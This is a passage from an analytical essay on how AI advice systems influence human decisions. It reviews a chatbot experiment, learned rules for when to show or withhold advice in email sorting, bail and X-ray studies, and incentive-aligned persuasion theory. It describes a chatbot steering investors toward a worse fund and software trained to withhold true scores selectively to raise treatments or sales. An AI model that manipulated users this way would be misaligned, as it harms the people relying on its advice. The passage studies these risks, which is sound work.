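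The gradual rise doesn't show that each worker was inconsistent, because averaging people with different personal cut-offs would produce the same curve. Tang and Ho say that the noise in their model can stand for such differences. The workers also had little money at stake and no experience with the task. Tang and Ho's model, which combines noisy choices with a distorted posterior, predicted the data much better than the Bayesian one, with squared errors of about 0.05 and 0.04 in the two groups, compared with 0.12 for the Bayesian model. They also show that a sender can still use the value-curve method to calculate its best rule when people's beliefs are distorted, as long as the curve reflects how people actually respond.

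### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

A chatbot that argues for a product departs further from the theory than an urn or a risk score does. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants decided how much to invest in an index fund and then chose between two fund providers. Both funds tracked the same index, but provider A charged a lower fee on each purchase and provider B charged a lower fee on the final value.

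Suppose, with invented numbers, that A charges 1 per purchase and takes 5% at the end, while B charges 4 and takes 1%. Someone who invests 100 at a time keeps the equivalent of 94.05 with A and 95.04 with B, before any market gains. The market multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so B is better however the market performs. For someone who invests 50 at a time, A is better. Each participant had one right answer regardless of how much risk they were willing to take, though most would have found it hard to see.

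Some participants got no advice, while others chatted with a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini that promoted a randomly chosen provider. Compared with no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. In another version, participants learned that their bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in their choice, and the effects were about the same size.

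In theory, a receiver who learns that the sender has an interest should trust the advice less, unless a rule binds the sender. A recommendation drawn at random carries no information about which fund is better, so a participant who knew about the draw should have ignored it. Instead, people followed it whichever fund it recommended. The experiment may still understate the value of disclosure in practice, since a single warning before a short chat gives people little chance to learn how the interest affects the advice. But Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Salvi and co-authors, in which telling shoppers that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

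Human advisers who earned a commission also steered participants, but less effectively than the bank's chatbot. The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. People who reported working as financial advisers influenced choices more than lay advisers did, but less than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments, based on ratings of the transcripts. Those ratings are weak evidence because GPT-5 mini produced them and also wrote the chatbot's advice.

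The limit of $\mu_0/t$ on how often a sender can get the receiver to act doesn't apply to this kind of influence. It assumes that the receiver already understands everything that follows from the facts she has, and that the sender can change her decisions only by revealing facts she doesn't have. In the investment experiment, the amount invested and the fees determined which provider was better. The receiver assumed in the theory would have worked this out herself, so no advice could have changed her choice. The chatbot influenced people who hadn't worked it out, by telling them what to conclude from the fees.

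Free text can also change how much someone cares about a side effect, or which comparison they think of, and so move the threshold $t$ itself. A supplier could stay within the limit for every score its software displays and still exceed it through the explanation underneath. For software that writes its own arguments, a hospital or regulator would have to measure the influence directly, by randomly varying what the software promotes and counting how many decisions change.

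## Show-or-withhold rules learned from data

Designers can also build an advice rule from experiments that randomly vary what people see. They record how people decide with and without the advice, rather than deriving people's responses from Bayes' rule, and then train the software to show the advice where it improved decisions. Most of this work comes from computer science and assumes that the sender and the receiver both want accurate decisions.

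### The value of showing advice

Giacchetta and colleagues define the value of information for a case as the fall in a person's expected loss when the software shows its advice. Let $x$ be what the person can see anyway, $r_0(x)$ her expected loss if the software shows nothing, and $r_1(x)$ her expected loss if it shows the advice. Then

$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$

If the loss counts errors, a value of 0.1 means that showing the advice prevents one error in every ten such cases. This value is never negative for a receiver who applies Bayes' rule and acts on her beliefs. Giacchetta and colleagues measure it on the decisions people actually make, so it can be negative.

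Suppose people who sort emails without help miss 40% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly reject 10% of the legitimate ones. With the software's advice, they miss 20% and wrongly reject 18%. If 20% of one kind of email is fraudulent, the advice raises the error rate on that kind from 16% to 18.4%. If 60% of another kind is fraudulent, the advice lowers the error rate from 28% to 19.2%. The software should therefore advise only on the second kind. The method uses one model to estimate the probability of each answer and separate models to estimate how often people get each answer wrong, with and without advice.

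The software may also have a budget, for example because each piece of advice costs money or attention. If it can advise in at most a share $B$ of cases, the best rule shows the advice when

$\text{VoI}(x) \geq \max\{0,\ q_{1-B}\},$

where $q_{1-B}$ is the value that a share $B$ of cases exceed. In other words, it ranks the cases by value and works down the list until the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. The supplier in the clinic also ranked patients and worked down a list, but it had to stop when its recommendation was no longer credible. The learned rule has no such constraint, because the method never asks what people conclude from a recommendation or a blank screen.

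*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* describes an earlier system from 2022, TeamRules, which gives advice as if-then rules and takes into account how likely the person is to accept it. Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of certain cases, the software is right in 80%, and she accepts half of its recommendations, whether or not they are right. Advising her raises her accuracy to 70%, half the gain from always accepting. TeamRules also counts the effort of dealing with advice that contradicts her judgement, so it may withhold advice that would make her slightly more accurate. It was tested on simulated people.

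### Estimating the value from experiments

A person cannot decide the same case afresh both with and without advice, so the value of information for a single decision cannot be observed. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate it as a causal effect by comparing the errors of people who saw the advice with the errors of others who judged similar cases without it. The comparison is valid if the two groups come from the same population, if the data include everything the software used to choose who saw the advice, and if both groups saw every kind of case. It also requires that a person's decision depend only on what the software shows her in that case.

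The estimates contain errors, and a rule that picks the cases with the highest estimated value will tend to pick overestimates. Giacchetta and colleagues limit the damage with a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates, $\hat B$ the share of cases in which the software advises, and $\hat\lambda$ the lowest estimated value at which it does so. Then

$\text{loss under the rule} - \text{loss with no advice} \leq \sqrt{\hat B}\,\varepsilon - \hat\lambda \hat B.$

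If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the software advises in a quarter of cases, each with an estimated value of at least 0.05, the rule can add at most 3.75 errors per 100 cases. If each estimated value is at least 0.2 instead, the bound is zero. A second bound shows that the learned rule makes at most about 7 more errors per 100 cases than the best possible rule when both advise in a quarter of cases.

The method was tested on recorded decisions about 1,000 emails, which 300 people had sorted into fraudulent and legitimate. People were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. The learned rule reached about 81% when it could advise on up to 30% of emails. When the limit was 70% or higher, accuracy fell slightly below 79%, because the rule also gave advice where it wrongly predicted that advice would help. A simpler rule, which advised on the emails that were hardest for the model, never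 did better than giving no advice, since the model's advice on a hard email doesn't necessarily help a person.

In a second test, people sorted 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories. The advice was a set of labels, which the researchers built to include the right one 95% of the time. Accuracy was 77% without the advice, 85% when everyone saw it, and 86% under the learned rule with a 90% budget. When advice helps in almost every case, a rule for withholding it can improve accuracy only slightly. When the researchers required the sets to include the right label 99% of the time, about a third of the sets listed all 16 labels, and no rule did better than showing every set.

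### Software that chooses against people who ask

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies, with 272 participants on emails and 273 on photographs. Each participant judged 20 items. For some participants the learned rule chose when to advise, and the others could request advice themselves. Half of the participants could receive advice on at most 6 items, and the rest on at most 14.

| | Photographs | Emails |
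|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the rule chose | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy when people asked | 77% | 83% |
| Advice followed when the rule chose | 91% | 85% |
| Advice followed when people asked | 93% | 96% |
| Accuracy if the software's answer had replaced the person's whenever the rule chose to advise | 82% | 85% |

The rule's advantage on photographs was statistically significant, but the one-point difference on emails was not. Participants were less willing to follow email advice they hadn't asked for, which lowered their accuracy because the advice was right about 94% of the time.

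The studies don't show that the rule gave advice at the right moments, since no group received advice at random times or on every item. The gain on photographs may come from the amount of advice. With a limit of 14, the rule gave advice on 14 photographs, while participants asked for help with only 6 on average. They had a reason to hold back, because ties for a bonus went to whoever had asked less often. Participants also often asked about items on which the rule would not have given advice. When they requested advice on an email, the rule would have given it 31% of the time under the low limit and 56% under the high one, compared with 25% and 45% if they had made requests at random.

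### The bail experiment

Noti and Chen compared their learned rule with showing advice at random times and with showing it every time. They recruited 1,096 online workers and asked each to estimate, for 50 criminal defendants, the probability that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The workers made 54,800 predictions in total, and the researchers knew how the defendants had actually behaved.

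Participants first gave their own estimate for each defendant. The software then either showed an algorithm's score, which they could adopt or ignore, or moved on to the next defendant. A learned rule determined whether to show the score, based on the defendant's record, the score and the participant's estimate. Noti and Chen trained the rule on 6,250 predictions from 250 earlier participants who had seen no scores, so that it would show the score when the score was likely to be closer to the outcome than the participant's estimate. In the experiment, the rule showed the score for 37% of predictions.

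In the table, the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. "Accepted" means the participant adopted a score that differed from her own estimate. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as a high-risk rating.

| When the software showed the score | Quadratic score | Advice accepted | Non-violators rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk |
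|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the learned rule chose | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Exactly when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The last row is a benchmark that no real system could reach, because the software used the actual outcomes to time its advice.

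The learned rule beat constant advice, but the scores are close together and the task is hard. Someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would score about 0.78 or 0.79, so participants with the learned rule did only as well as a person who ignored the cases. The algorithm alone scored 0.80. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, 1 minus the absolute difference between the answer and the outcome. On that score, participants with the learned rule got 0.62 and the algorithm about 0.60. But the linear score rewards extreme answers, and answering "0%" every time would earn at least 0.67, more than participants earned even with perfectly timed advice.

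The learned rule also changed the mix of errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would violate their terms. With constant advice, participants rate 125 violators as low-risk and 266 non-violators as high-risk. With the learned rule, the figures are 154 and 160. Total errors fall by a fifth, but 29 more violators get a low rating. Drawing the line at 30% implicitly treats one missed violator as 2.3 times as bad as one false alarm, since the action threshold equals $L/(G+L)$. With that weighting, the learned rule's advantage shrinks from 20% to 7%. Constant advice would be better at this cut-off if a missed violator were more than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

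The share of violators rated low-risk rose from 38.6% to 49.8% among Black defendants and from 51.3% to 54.8% among white defendants. Only the rise among Black defendants was statistically significant.

The training target probably explains much of the change. An outcome is either 0 or 1, so the lower of two estimates is always closer when the defendant commits no violation. Suppose the algorithm correctly gives a defendant a 40% risk. If the participant estimated 60%, the score will be closer to the outcome 60% of the time, so the software shows it. If she estimated 20%, the score will be closer only 40% of the time. Noti and Chen set the cut-off for advising at 42%, so the software stays silent, although seeing the score would cut her expected squared error from 0.28 to 0.24.

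A rule that had learned this target perfectly would therefore show people the score of a defendant with a risk below 42% only when it lowered their estimate of that risk. Every score shown would be true, but nearly all of them would push people in the same direction. Noti and Chen kept the algorithm separate from the advice rule so that training could not distort the scores to influence people, but the rule can still select true scores in a one-sided way. Training on squared error instead would remove this particular bias.

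### When the response depends on the rule

The learned rules rest on the assumption that people respond to a given screen the same way whatever rule produced it. In the economic models, people's response to a blank screen depends on the rule.

The bail experiment provides evidence against a fixed response, because earlier advice changed how people judged new defendants. All five groups had the same information when they made their first estimate for each defendant, before any advice on that defendant. Those estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52.5% of cases in the group without advice, 58.0% with constant advice and 62.5% with the learned rule. Participants answered "0%" in 10.5% of cases without advice and 11% under the learned rule. Those who always saw the algorithm's scores, which were never zero, did so only about 2% of the time, although such answers tended to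 be more accurate than average. Although advice changed people's judgments, the rule's training data came from people who had received none.

Participants also adopted the score more often when they saw it only occasionally, about 70% of the time compared with 30.5% when they always saw it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but the wording also differed between groups. Participants under the learned rule read that their estimate was "likely to have high error", while those advised at random times saw only the score. Within the random group, people who received less advice accepted a larger share of it (a correlation of −0.23). But the software also gave no advice when a participant's estimate matched the score, so people who already agreed with the algorithm received less advice, and they may have been more willing to accept it anyway.

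Silence can also change people's behaviour. In Giacchetta and colleagues' method, the choice to advise depends only on information the person can also see, so in theory someone who has used all of that information learns nothing from a blank screen. In the email study, a blank screen revealed almost nothing about whether an email was fraudulent. About 43% of all the test emails were fraudulent, compared with 43% of those without advice under the low limit and 46% under the high one.

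When the system withheld advice, the screen stated that the system had determined that "assistance is not required", a message that nobody in the training data had seen. For about 30% of the emails with that message, earlier participants had done better with the advice than without it, though this figure is rough because there were only about six judgements per email. A participant who trusted the message might have read those emails less carefully.

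Noti and Chen's rule does depend on the hidden score, so silence carries information about it. A participant who estimated 60% and received no advice could suspect that the score was no lower, but she could not use this because the software made her first estimate final. Advice can also reveal more than its number. With perfect timing, a score below the participant's estimate proved that the defendant had committed no violation, so a participant who knew the rule would have answered "0%". Instead, people adopted the displayed score 72% of the time, like the naive readers in the models of silence.

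In the simplest case, it does no harm if people learn what a withheld score means. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the software and the doctor share a goal, and the doctor has no other evidence. Without the software, she takes the action that is better on average. The rule shows her a score only when it should change that action. In the remaining cases, her usual action has an even larger average advantage, so she does the same thing whether or not she knows why the score is missing.

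Learning a show-or-withhold rule from data can do harm when people look for their own evidence. An example is the software that detects only severe illness, used by doctors who can also examine patients themselves. The method would learn to show "severe" or a blank screen, because this adds 43 per 1,000 patients to the value of decisions made by doctors who don't know the rule. Once doctors worked out what the blank meant and stopped examining those patients, the value of their decisions would fall by more than that gain.

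Retraining on new data would hide the problem. Suppose the software occasionally withheld a "severe" finding at random to measure the value of showing it. Doctors would take the blank screen to mean "not severe" and leave the patient untreated. The measured value of showing "severe" would rise from 43 to 300 per 1,000 patients, even though decisions would by then be worse than without the software.

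To detect this, a hospital needs to randomise the rule as well as the display. It could assign some staff to the learned rule, some to constant advice and some to no software, then compare their decisions on cases where all three groups see the same screen. If staff responded to a given screen the same way under every rule, those decisions would be equally good. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 decisions per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person resemble one another. The comparison would have to run long enough for staff to learn what the absence of advice means, or include a group that is told the rule. To test the effect of scarcity, the hospital could vary how often the advice appears and keep its wording the same.

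### Choosing among displays

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, drop part of the fixed-response assumption. They treat each way of presenting the AI's output as a separate action, and let the person's response depend on which one she sees. The software can also act without consulting her. Their method learns from records of past decisions to predict the result of every action in every kind of case. Whoever deploys the software then specifies how heavily to penalize each error and the use of the person's time, and the software takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. These penalties can change without retraining.

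The records must include every action in every kind of case. If past software chose each action with probability at least $\gamma$, the amount of data the guarantee requires grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so lowering $\gamma$ from 10% to 5% quadruples it. The method also assumes that people respond to a given display the same way after deployment. Even with enough data, its estimates would be wrong if a blank screen acquired a new meaning.

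One of Gao and colleagues' tests uses 159 radiologists' assessments of 324 chest X-rays, from an earlier study that randomly varied what information the radiologists saw. The software could rely on the AI alone, on a radiologist alone, or on a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. They trained the method on 259 of the X-rays and tested it on the other 65. The table shows the results when a radiologist's time costs nothing. The score is 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the diagnosis, and the last column is a plain average of the other two.

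| Policy | Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) | Cardiomediastinal abnormality (in the heart or central chest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 | 0.733 |
| Radiologist with AI, always | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.757 |
| Learned policy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.782 |

The learned policy beat the best single policy by 0.025. About half of this gain needs no case-by-case choice, because a hospital that used radiologists with AI for the first condition and the AI alone for the second would average 0.770. The remaining gain of 0.012 could easily be due to chance, given only 65 X-rays. For the second condition, the learned policy consulted a radiologist on 78.5% of X-rays and did no better than the AI alone. When Gao and colleagues set a penalty of 0.02 per consultation, that share fell to 1.5%.

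Like the linear score in the bail experiment, this score can reward answers that are more extreme than the true probability. If the probability of disease is 40%, a radiologist who says so scores 0.52 on average, and one who says "0%" scores 0.60. Some of the differences between policies may therefore reflect how extreme the radiologists' answers were.

### Training for the sender's goal

The value-of-information method works for any loss function. A supplier that earns a fee per treatment could choose a loss that counts untreated patients instead of errors, and the software would then show its advice whenever that makes treatment more likely. The same ranking gives the best rule under a budget.

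A rule that aims to increase sales is easier to learn than one that aims for accuracy. The software can record immediately whether the doctor ordered treatment, but to measure errors, a hospital has to find out whether each patient was ill, which may take months or never happen. A supplier with a large log of treatment decisions and few confirmed diagnoses could train a good rule for sales but only a poor one for accuracy.

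A supplier could learn a selective display rule without any theory of persuasion. Suppose a doctor enters a provisional decision and then follows any score she sees. If the supplier showed and withheld scores at random, it would find that high scores after a "no" added treatments and that scores after a "yes" never did. Training to increase treatments would then produce a rule that corrects only her mistaken refusals, although nobody had chosen to leave her mistaken treatments uncorrected.

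A supplier that trains its software on naive doctors may lose its advantage as they learn. If the doctors' thresholds for treating vary, training would lead the software to hide low scores, because these doctors infer nothing from a blank screen. If the thresholds are evenly spread, all the extra treatments gained by hiding scores would disappear once the doctors understood that a blank screen meant a low score.

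Gao and colleagues' method would let a company switch goals without collecting new data. It works with any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the final decision and the true state, including a loss of 1 for every untreated patient, ill or not. A hospital could buy a model that its developer had trained and tested for accuracy, and an administrator could later switch it to maximizing revenue by changing one setting. Gao and colleagues list manipulation of human judgement as a risk and call for transparency and auditing.

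An auditor could not tell from the displayed scores alone which goal the software had. A sales target produces one-sided selection, but the bail rule's accuracy target would also favour scores that lower people's estimates. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the training target.
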